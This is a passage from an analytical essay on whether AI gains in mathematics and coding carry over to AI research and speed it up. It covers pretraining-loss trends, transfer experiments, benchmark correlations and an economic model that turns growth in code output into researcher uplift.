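These models were tiny, at no more than 10¹⁹ operations each, and Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models. They also argue that better recipes helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, a benefit their experiment could not measure. Both points suggest that data is less important than the 12-fold figure implies, but they don't strengthen the case for theory, since researchers found most of the better recipes by experiment too.

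Theory might matter more if AI became much better at producing it. A commenter on Jacob Hilton's essay *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* hopes that superhuman mathematicians could help people explain why deep learning works, and so replace brute-force experiments with principled design. This is possible, but a lack of proofs may not be the main obstacle. A theorem about training has to start from assumptions about the network and the text it learns from, and assumptions simple enough to reason about often don't hold for real models. A system that could prove anything provable would still need experiments to find out which assumptions were true. Another commenter on the essay reports hearing from mathematicians that knowing what to prove is a similar bottleneck in their own field.

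Models' mathematical ability, like their programming ability, is uneven. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, that models were much stronger in optimization than in algebraic geometry or number theory. Litt guessed that OpenAI's own experts had produced a lot of training data for optimization. Models also did better on problems they could explore by writing code. AI has since far surpassed the overall level Litt estimated, which was about that of a contest for strong high-school students. If some of the unevenness remains, it favours AI research, because optimization is the branch of mathematics most relevant to training models.

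### Everyday calculations about experiments

Prime Intellect's contest shows how ordinary quantitative reasoning helps a researcher. The contest required eight runs for a record, which was enough to confirm an improvement of about 0.0014 in the loss. The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the improvement, so confirming an improvement of 0.0005 to the same standard would take about 64 runs. A researcher who doesn't know this will keep some changes that did well by chance and discard some that would have helped.

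Before starting an experiment, researchers also have to estimate how much computation it will need. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word). A model with a billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or three and a half days on one H100 GPU at a typical efficiency. If only one day is available, the researcher needs more chips or a smaller model.

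Mathematical ability is most clearly a component of research ability here, because nearly every experiment involves calculations like these. But they require undergraduate mathematics at most, and models could do them before they could win olympiad medals. Progress from olympiad problems to famous open conjectures adds very little to their ability to do these calculations. The agents that stopped their runs before the learning rate had come down failed to consider what the unfinished curve would look like, though they had the mathematics to do so.

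Mathematical ability might also help indirectly, by making a model a better programmer. A commenter on Hilton's essay argues that a superhuman mathematician would almost by definition be a superhuman programmer, because under the Curry–Howard correspondence a formal proof can be read as a program. This works when somebody can state exactly what the program must do. Nobody can write a formal specification for "a schedule that trains a better model", and a program derived from a proof may be far too slow to use. Whether mathematical training improves a model's ordinary programming is an empirical question that falls under the transfer claim.

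### The argument that AI research will follow mathematics

Even if mathematics contributes little to AI research directly, its recent history may preview what will happen in AI research, as OpenAI's chief scientist suggested in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. On this view, the best single measure of progress is how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

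The measure is the loss, which Pachocki calls log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, and the loss for a test text is the average over all its tokens. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists Pachocki's main figures, including a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of 37%, and about 0.91, or 40%, for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76, or 47%, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, and thinks pretraining research could conceivably have a rapid series of fundamental advances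 of its own as soon as 2027.

In this account, mathematics and AI research both improve because the underlying predictor improves, and better mathematics does not itself cause better research. A prohibition that let companies keep improving pretraining for the sake of mathematics would therefore also let research ability improve. Freezing pretraining and allowing only extra mathematical training might prevent this, depending on how well such training transfers to research.

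METR examined OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

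If AI caused that change, it would be strong evidence that AI's existing skills already speed up research, but a backlog of ordinary human research and unused computing power at OpenAI could produce a similar curve. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described the model that arrived around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. This explanation would also account for why the loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

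The measurement also has problems. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens during the period, and the chart may not correct for this. The sample of test code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact, although Mowshowitz doubts it. Broader measures of ability do not show the same break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. The break probably reflects some real improvement in pretraining, but it doesn't show how much of the work AI did. METR's separate assessment of Anthropic, which drew on internal data, is better evidence on that.

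The loss also misses much of what made models good at mathematics. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which Anthropic's chief science officer publishes the company's own loss curve, also notes that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates the size of the omission for models that anyone can download, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Among reasoning models with the same loss, scores still rose 52% as fast as they did among the best such models overall. A loss of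 0.76 is therefore unlikely to have been enough by itself to start the avalanche in mathematics, and 0.70 may not be enough to start one in pretraining.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, makes an argument that starts from how fast AI improved at mathematics and does not depend on the loss curve. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Patel concedes Ord's point that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields, but AI solved the prize problem without being able to do either.

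Patel argues that this weakness matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a new concept is often more valuable to them than many settled conjectures. AI companies mainly want a method that trains better models, and they will use it whether or not anybody knows why it works. Patel thinks that many advances came from persistence and from combining existing ideas. The transformer is the main example. Researchers already had attention, its central mechanism, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, the kind of search that succeeded in mathematics would be more useful in AI research. Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

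Cindy Wu objected that a score has to exist before anyone can raise it, and that most of the difficulty lies in turning a vague goal into a score that a system can't cheat. Patel answered in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that AI research has many good scores, such as the loss in pretraining. For general ability, researchers could measure how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or test whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. Patel added that a good learning method tends to help in many areas, as the transformer did after its inventors built it for translation.

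The reply is good for pretraining but weaker elsewhere. Reasoning models were among the most important advances of recent years, and an agent optimizing only for loss would have missed them, as GPT-4o and o3 show. The advance would have shown up on a mathematics benchmark, but someone had to decide to measure mathematics. Scores in AI research also take a lot of compute to obtain. A computer can check a formal proof with little compute, and a correct proof stays correct, whereas a change that helps a small model may fail on a large one, and only a large training run can confirm that it works. AI research is probably more like mathematics than most jobs are, but Patel's timetable assumes that it is very much like mathematics.

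In an essay written soon after the 2025 olympiad, Hilton also started from the ease of checking but reached a more cautious conclusion. Hilton thought AI could plausibly become vastly superhuman at mathematics while remaining worse than people at most white-collar jobs for several years. Such an AI could answer within hours any problem that a human mathematician could solve in ten years. Automatic checking would let developers train AI on problems beyond human ability, if they could generate enough of them and translate informal mathematics into a form that a computer can verify.

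Most jobs have no such check. Developers would have to collect slow and expensive feedback from the real world, and Hilton thought building the means to collect it could easily cause a lag of two to five years or more. Hilton also expected little transfer from advanced mathematics, because the more specialized an area is, the more a system relies on intuitions specific to it. Events so far have roughly matched these expectations. AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, and Patel complains that GPT-6 still can't do a video editor's job.

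This is good evidence that AI can get better at mathematics without getting better at everything, but much weaker evidence about AI research. Hilton set aside the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, and said in the discussion that AI research "might be a different story". One commenter thought Hilton's forecast depended heavily on this exclusion. The commenter expected AI that was superhuman at everything easy to check to handle much of the coding and some small experiments, and guessed that fully automating research engineering would make AI progress about three times as fast. But the commenter agreed even more strongly with a version of Hilton's forecast in which AI is vastly superhuman at mathematics and still can't fully automate AI research.

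## Whether training on code and mathematics improves other research skills

Training on code and mathematics could plausibly improve other research skills because a language model uses the same parameters for every task. Some of what a model learns from mathematics problems is useful only in mathematics, such as a particular identity, but some is general, such as checking an intermediate result or abandoning an approach that isn't working. A model that learns to debug programs gets practice at guessing the cause of a fault and choosing a test that could prove the guess wrong, much as a researcher does when a training run comes out worse than expected.

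Training can also make a model worse at other tasks. It changes parameters that the model already uses for them, and if the amount of pretraining is fixed, more code means less other text.

The models that are best at coding and mathematics tend to be best at everything else, but this is weak evidence that training on code and mathematics improves other skills. A developer who builds a larger model and trains it on more data usually improves all its skills at once, so coding scores would predict research scores even if training on code taught a model nothing except code. Testing whether skills transfer requires keeping the model the same size and changing only what it trains on.

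### Training on mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 publicly available models that developers had tuned for reasoning. To measure how far gains in mathematics extended to other tasks, they defined a Transferability Index. They divided the change in each benchmark score by the original score, averaged these relative gains within each group of benchmarks, and compared the groups:

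Transferability Index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tasks) ÷ (average relative gain on mathematics)

If a model's mathematics score rises from 40 to 60, a gain of 50%, and its coding score rises from 20 to 25, a gain of 25%, the index is 50. A negative index means the model got better at mathematics and worse at the other tasks.

Most of the models that did well at mathematics did not transfer their gains to other tasks. The training method predicted transfer better than the model's size or design. Reinforcement learning usually produced some transfer, while supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions, often left models worse at tasks such as following instructions.

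These models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They took one model with 14 billion parameters, Qwen3-14B-Base, and one set of mathematics problems. One copy of the model learned to imitate correct solutions by a larger model. Another wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. These are some of the scores, in percent:

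| Benchmark | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

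Both copies learned a lot of mathematics. Reinforcement learning also raised the programming score by 11 points, while imitation lowered it by 8. So training on mathematics alone can make a model better at programming, at least on contest problems, depending on the method.

The index can exaggerate transfer. A third copy, which imitated solutions that the larger model wrote without extended reasoning, got an index of 741.5 on the other reasoning tasks, mainly because the index divides by the gain in mathematics, and this copy had barely improved there. ACPBench also inflates the apparent transfer, since every copy rose from 10.7 to more than 65. A model that has had no post-training often fails a test because it doesn't answer in the expected form, so part of this rise may have little to do with planning. On the other three reasoning benchmarks, the average relative gain was about 26% after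 reinforcement learning and about −1% after imitation. The transfer from reinforcement learning therefore looks real, but it is much smaller than the 176% gain in mathematics.

Huan and colleagues think reinforcement learning transfers better because it changes the model less. It strengthens solutions the model could already write, whereas imitation makes the model write more like another model. On mathematics questions, the internal activity of the copy trained by reinforcement learning had changed less than half as much as that of the copy trained by imitation. But on tasks that needed little reasoning, where the two copies' scores differed most, their internal activity had changed by almost the same amount, so the amount of change can't be the whole explanation.

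### Training on code

Code typically makes up 10% to 30% of pretraining text, and several earlier studies found that it improves reasoning in general. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* by pretraining models from scratch on about 10 trillion tokens. They separated executable code, stripped of comments and explanations, from pages that mix code with ordinary language, such as notebooks and question-and-answer pages. They then replaced the executable code with more of everything else, keeping the total amount of training the same.

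Training on executable code made the models much better at programming but did not improve their reasoning in general. The models trained on it scored 14% lower on mathematics benchmarks on average. They scored 23% lower on MATH and 47% lower on the harder OlympiadBench, but about the same on the easy problems of GSM8K. They also scored about 2% lower on two tests of common sense.

Mathematics had a more favourable effect on programming. Zhao and colleagues found that models trained with mathematical text scored 37% higher on Codeforces problems and 11% higher on LiveCodeBench than models trained without it. This agrees with the gain Huan and colleagues found from reinforcement learning. However, the models trained with mathematical text scored 17% lower on CruxEval, which tests whether a model can work out what a program will do.

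The earlier studies probably reached a different conclusion because they defined code more broadly. One of them recommended making code about a quarter of the training text, but it counted web markup such as HTML as code. Web pages contain a lot of explanation and general knowledge, and Zhao and colleagues attribute much of the improvement in reasoning to such mixed material. They also replaced some of their mathematical text with more structured mathematics, which typically set out subgoals and worked through cases separately. Average mathematics scores rose by nearly 18%, while programming scores fell by only about 1%.

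This is good evidence against the simple idea that code teaches a model to reason, but it doesn't show that training on code contributes nothing. The models trained on code were trained on less of everything else, so a developer who added code without removing other text might see no losses. A finished program also omits most of the work of writing it, including the parts that most resemble research, which are the plan, the failed attempts and the debugging.

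In *Understanding by Reconstruction*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model reconstruct how a developer might have written each of about 300,000 software projects, including the plans, the reasoning and the order in which the developer read and wrote files. They then trained versions of Llama-3-8B, a fairly small and old model, on 20 billion more tokens. Only 12% of the training text differed between versions, and that part contained either the raw code or the reconstructions.

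The better set of reconstructions raised the score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from 34.8 to 37.2. Scores on MATH rose from 2.2 to 3.8, and on BBH, a varied set of reasoning problems, from 66.3 to 67.0. Zeng and colleagues also used questions about the skills needed to search for information and write it up. The average score on these questions rose from 29.2 to 30.0, but the score for open-ended planning fell from 16.1 to 10.4. These differences are small, and some may be noise.

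The same experiment included a more informative comparison, with an existing training mixture. Using raw code for that 12% more than doubled the score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, from 16.5 to 34.8. Scores on two tests of general reasoning fell slightly, from 66.7 to 66.3 on BBH and from 36.9 to 35.8 on AGIEval, which uses questions from human exams.

Coding can also improve a model's other work without any transfer, because the model can use programs as tools. In *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks*, Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025) let ordinary language models run Python while answering questions. They gave the models two worked examples for each kind of task and changed no parameters. DeepSeek V3's average over eight tasks rose from 39.6 to 67.2, compared with 54.7 for DeepSeek R1, a version with extensive reasoning training. Even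 its score for correcting typing errors rose from 50 to 80. A research agent could similarly simulate an experiment before deciding whether to run it, and better coding would then improve its research decisions even if its unaided judgement had not improved.

### Training on machine learning itself

None of these experiments measured performance on machine learning research, but *MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured machine learning engineering on 22 of the Kaggle competitions in MLE-bench. The starting model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a publicly available model with 35 billion parameters, which won a medal in 37.9% of attempts before this training. It first learned to imitate examples of general coding and tool use, and then examples of machine learning engineering. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, it ran its own experiments and received a reward after each one.

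The resulting model, MLExpert, won medals in 72.7% of attempts, or about 16 of 22 competitions. This matched Kimi-K3, a much larger model. Two other models of MLExpert's size won medals in 39.4% and 47.0% of attempts. Skill at machine learning engineering therefore depends on training as well as scale, since the right training nearly doubled it without making the model larger.

The result is weaker evidence on whether coding training was responsible, because the comparison combines coding with a lot of practice at machine learning. According to *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), tests of ordinary software finish in seconds, but a single run of machine learning code takes nearly 200 seconds on average, because it may have to train a model from scratch. Developers who use this slower practice anyway presumably don't think ordinary coding is an adequate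 substitute. This is only indirect evidence, though, because they might want direct practice even if training on coding produced most of the improvement.

MLExpert also improved at tasks outside its Kaggle training, including designing better algorithms and improving the software around an AI agent. All of these tasks use the same trial-and-error loop as AutoResearch. Transfer may depend more on practice with that loop than on the subject. If so, training a model to make ordinary software faster could improve its AI research more than training it on a much larger amount of finished code, even though a rule based on subject matter would permit both.

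### What the correlations between benchmarks show

Direct experiments on transfer are scarce, but there are plenty of benchmark scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines them even though few models have taken all the same tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the index borrows a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

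1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how sharply scores rise around that point. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model at 140 on the index should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, as listed in Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

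Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, as they must for a single number to be useful. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that both rank the models identically. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one common factor accounts for about half of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the share at 75%, using 156 models and ten benchmarks.

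These figures would look much the same without transfer, so they are not strong evidence for it. If two benchmarks each had a correlation of 0.85 with the scale of a model's training and otherwise had nothing in common, their correlation with each other would be 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72. That is almost exactly the median that Epoch AI found. Epoch AI itself warns that training compute and release date strongly affect the correlations.

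Kearns (2026) tested this explanation on a large public collection of scores in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. A standard analysis found one dominant factor, which appeared mostly to reflect model size. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size contributes to several separate abilities that produce the scores. The dominant factor disappeared, and the new statistical model fitted the data better. This doesn't rule out transfer, but it leaves much less reason to infer transfer from the dominant factor.

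Epoch AI distinguishes two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each skill separately, and scores rise together because customers want all the skills. Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, much weaker factor. Models that ranked high on this factor were good at working as agents but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not made those versions exceptional at mathematics.

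*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the index's single scale with four and predicts held-out scores much better. Long software tasks help define one scale and hard mathematics problems help define another, which suggests that coding and mathematics are at least partly separate skills. But the scales are somewhat uncertain, because only 6% of the possible combinations of model and benchmark have a score and the analysis needed extra assumptions to produce a single answer.

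Coding and mathematics scores probably predict scores on machine learning tasks fairly well. WeirdML, in which models write programs that learn from unusual data, has a weight of 0.26 in Epoch AI's common factor. The weight is 0.25 for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixing. Scores on all three therefore rise and fall with general capability to a similar degree. Epoch AI's index is a poor way to check this for other research tasks, because it already includes METR's time horizons and PostTrainBench, in which agents post-train a model. Correlating either with the index would partly correlate a benchmark with itself.

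Coding scores don't reliably predict even other coding scores. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) compares ten models' results on short programming tests, taken before post-training, with how well the models later worked as coding agents. Some of the tests were far better predictors than others, but a developer could not have identified those in advance from the tests themselves. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) likewise warns against treating a gain on one benchmark as a gain in coding generally. There is also little data on other research skills. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* points out that many benchmarks measure engineering but few measure skills such as selecting experiments. A common factor across existing benchmarks is therefore very weak evidence about those skills.

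### How to separate the effect of coding from the effect of scale

A good experiment would give several copies of one model the same amount of further training and vary only how much of it was coding. The coding material would have to exclude machine learning programs, because those would train the model on AI research directly. The experiment would then compare the copies' research skills and repeat the comparison with models of several sizes. If more coding improved research skills at every size, coding would be the cause, but if those skills improved only with size, scale would explain the correlation between coding and research skills.

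A test of transfer should also require little or no programming. A better programmer will win more Kaggle medals even if nothing else about it has improved, which supports the composition claim but not the transfer claim. The experimenters could instead show each copy the same results and ask what they mean, or describe two experiments and ask which will work better. No published experiment appears to combine all these features. Huan and colleagues used most of this design, but they trained on mathematics and did not measure research.

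*TASTE*, a benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests research judgement without code. For each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, models had to say which one an experienced researcher had preferred. *TASTE* estimates that human experts would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and every other model scored within the range that guessing could produce.

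GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi-K3 were among the models that did no better than guessing, although they won medals in 77.3% and 72.7% of attempts in the Kaggle competitions. Years of progress in coding had evidently not given them much of this kind of judgement. But with only 92 pairs, a model that was slightly better than chance could easily appear to be guessing, and the researchers' preferences were noisy. The proposals also concerned safety, where good ideas may be harder to recognise than in work that aims at a lower loss. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators doubted that gains on one such benchmark would readily improve a model's results on others, since models would already be much stronger if they did.

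Nobody appears to have deliberately trained a model to be strong at code and weak at machine learning research. MLExpert suggests that leaving out practice at machine learning could make a real difference, because a model of the same size without that practice won only about half as many medals. It also suggests the difference would be easy to undo. Du and colleagues started from a model anyone can download, so if a developer released a strong coding model without this practice, somebody else could add it.

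## How much a gain in coding speeds up AI research

Better coding could speed up AI research even if models' judgement did not improve, because researchers would finish their programs sooner and have more time for other work. Suppose a researcher spends half of each project coding and half on other work, such as planning, reading and interpreting results, and that neither half can substitute for the other. A 10-day project would then take 7.5 days if AI doubled coding speed, about 5.6 days if coding became eight times as fast, and still 5 days if coding became instantaneous.

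Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies how much a researcher gets done in a given time. In this example it is 1.33 when coding speed doubles, 1.78 when coding is eight times as fast, and never more than 2. The general limit is 1 ÷ (1 − a), where a is the share of their time researchers spent coding before AI. If research worked like this, the acceleration claim would be true only for a while. Researchers would get most of the possible benefit by the time coding was eight times as fast, and further progress in coding would add little.

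Research is rarely so rigid. When code is quick to write, a researcher can run five versions of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run, so extra code can partly replace thinking. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. It is zero for left and right shoes, since an extra left shoe can't replace a missing right one, and very high for butter and margarine.

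### What eight times as much code implies

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the amount rose sharply after the company released its coding agent, Claude Code. In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what this growth would mean for researcher uplift, though some colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

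The model treats research output, Y, as a mixture of code and everything else:

Y = [a × C^r + (1 − a) × R^r]^(1/r), where r = (e − 1) ÷ e

Here C is the amount of code, R is the amount of other work, and e is the elasticity of substitution. C and R both equal 1 before AI, so Y starts at 1 and later equals the uplift, U.

AI makes coding s times as fast and, by assumption, does nothing for the other work. If researchers now spend a share t of their time coding, then C = s × t ÷ a and R = (1 − t) ÷ (1 − a). Kwa assumes that they choose the t that produces the most research. Setting the derivative of Y to zero gives

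t ÷ (1 − t) = [a ÷ (1 − a)] × s^(e − 1)

When e is 1, researchers spend the same share of their time coding as before. When e is below 1, they cut back, because a shortage of other work is holding them up. When e is above 1, they code more, because an hour of coding has become the better use of their time. Putting this t back into the formulas gives the uplift and the growth in code output, M:

U = [(1 − a) + a × s^(e − 1)]^(1/(e − 1))

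M = s^e × U^(1 − e)

At e = 0, the uplift formula reduces to the calculation for the ten-day project. At e = 1, it would divide by zero, but its limit is U = s^a, and M equals s. In that case, if researchers used to spend half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code, then a = 0.5 and M = s = 8, so the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

Outsiders don't know s or e. But once the growth in code is fixed at eightfold, each value of e allows only one value of s, and the uplift hardly changes:

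| Elasticity of substitution (e) | Coding speed-up needed (s) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

When e = 2, the uplift U is (1 + s) ÷ 2 and the growth in code is s² ÷ U. Setting that growth to 8 gives s² = 4 + 4s, so s is 4.83 and U is 2.91. Coding is less than five times as fast as before, but researchers now spend 83% of their time on it. When e = 0.5, they spend only 17% of their time coding, so coding must be 23 times as fast to yield the same amount of code. That leaves them time to do 1.66 times as much of everything else. The uplift is therefore nearly the same whether researchers use a modest speed-up heavily or a huge one sparingly.

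The agreement is also partly luck. Kwa shows that a small change in e affects the uplift in proportion to (ln M)² ÷ 2 − ln M, which is zero when M is about 7.39, close to the eightfold growth in code. If code had grown only fourfold, the uplift would range from 2.14 at e = 0.5 down to 1.87 at e = 2. At twentyfold growth, it would range from 3.4 up to 6.0. So if code output keeps rising, the same method will soon give a much wider range of estimates.

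The assumed share of time spent coding matters far more than the elasticity. At e = 1, the uplift from eight times as much code would be 2 if researchers had spent a third of their time coding, and 4.3 if they had spent 70%. Kwa's 50% is roughly the median answer of the people Kwa asked. An AI company could determine the share by surveying its staff about how they used to spend their time.

The eightfold growth also counts against the strict bottleneck. If extra code were useless without extra planning and interpretation, researchers who spent their time sensibly would write at most twice as much code, however fast they could write it. Kwa goes further and rules out any elasticity below about 0.5, because researchers at Anthropic probably spend more than 17% of their time coding and probably don't code more than 23 times as fast.

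AI may also speed up low-stakes coding, such as throwaway scripts, much more than high-stakes coding, such as the code that a large training run depends on. Kwa tried a version of the model in which the speed-up for high-stakes coding is the cube root of the speed-up for low-stakes coding. If researchers used to divide their coding time equally between the two, low-stakes coding is now 22.6 times as fast, high-stakes coding is 2.8 times as fast, and the uplift is 2.49. Other plausible divisions give an uplift between 2.33 and 2.66.

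### From faster researchers to faster research

Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so getting 2.83 times as much done doesn't let them produce better AI 2.83 times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research suggests that the overall research speed-up might be roughly U^0.55 × K^0.45, where U is the uplift in how much researchers get done and K is the growth in computing power. By this formula, if computing power stays constant, an uplift of 2.83 makes research about 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. With a strict bottleneck, even infinitely fast coding would speed up research overall by a factor of only 1.46.

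In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic said AI's effect was "well short of" a doubling of the overall pace of progress. Kwa doesn't think this contradicts an uplift above 2, since Anthropic was describing research as a whole and Kwa was describing researchers. The dates also help explain the difference. Code output in the first quarter was 5.8 times the old level, not 8, and with that figure the same steps give an uplift of 2.4 and an overall speed-up of 1.6.

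Kwa doesn't find the lower overall figure reassuring, because computing power is roughly tripling every year, which alone multiplies research input by about 1.6 annually. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, research would go about five times as fast, with AI's help contributing only a factor of two.

The exponent is a weak point in this reasoning. In a METR note (2026), two of the economists behind *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* call the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the feedback loop. With an exponent of 0.4, Kwa's uplift would make research 1.5 times as fast, and with 0.7 slightly more than twice as fast. The economists list several shortages that could stall an acceleration, including data, experiments and the computing power to train or run models. They don't find the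 evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How much of the new code is useful

Models tend to write longer programs than people do, so the calculation so far needs adjusting, because it treats a line of code in 2026 as equal to one in 2023. In METR's early-2025 trial, which randomly assigned software tasks to be done with or without AI, ten developers did some tasks each way. They added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines with AI, with a central estimate of 1.83. Dividing the eightfold increase in lines by 1.83 leaves an increase of about 4.4 times after adjusting for longer programs, which gives an uplift of about 2.1 and an overall speed-up of 1.5.

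Kwa doubts that wordiness explains more than half of the growth. Code output was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and it more than tripled in the next two quarters. The newer models don't seem much wordier than the ones they replaced, so most of that later rise probably reflects more work. But Kwa notes that researchers who produce code very quickly may no longer have time to read it, and unread code can become bloated.

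Much of the new code may also add little value. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of all the tasks in a project and a complete redo of a project's statistics for a single check. Nobody would have done either by hand. If people choose sensibly, code that they can write 25 times as fast with AI must be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much per line as the code they would otherwise have written. That minimum is low, so a company could produce an enormous amount of such code without getting much more research.

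Several of these doubts together can lower the estimate considerably. Nate Rush, a colleague who found an uplift of 2 plausible, told Kwa that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much useful code, an uplift of about 1.6 and an overall speed-up of only 1.3. Kwa settles on a central estimate of 2.5 and thinks an uplift below 2 would require very large effects of this kind, but Rush's assumptions seem quite ordinary and still put it well below 2.

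Anthropic's total includes code for its products as well as its research. Suppose its product and research teams wrote equal amounts of code before AI, and that product code has since grown twelvefold and research code fourfold. Total code would still have grown eightfold, but the uplift for researchers would be 2 instead of 2.83. Kwa accepts that gains outside research would mean a smaller research acceleration. Anthropic could settle this by publishing separate figures for its research code.

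Kwa's method also assumes that people spend their time where it helps research most, which may not be true. Coding with an agent can be more fun than reading papers, and managers can count merged code much more easily than good ideas. People are also not good at noticing how AI affects their own work. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made their tasks take 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

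That trial used much weaker models than today's. In a February update, METR (2026) judged that AI was probably speeding developers up more by then, but its newer data were weak evidence of how much, because METR had cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who took part, and couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. In a later survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 in March 2027. METR's staff gave lower answers than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

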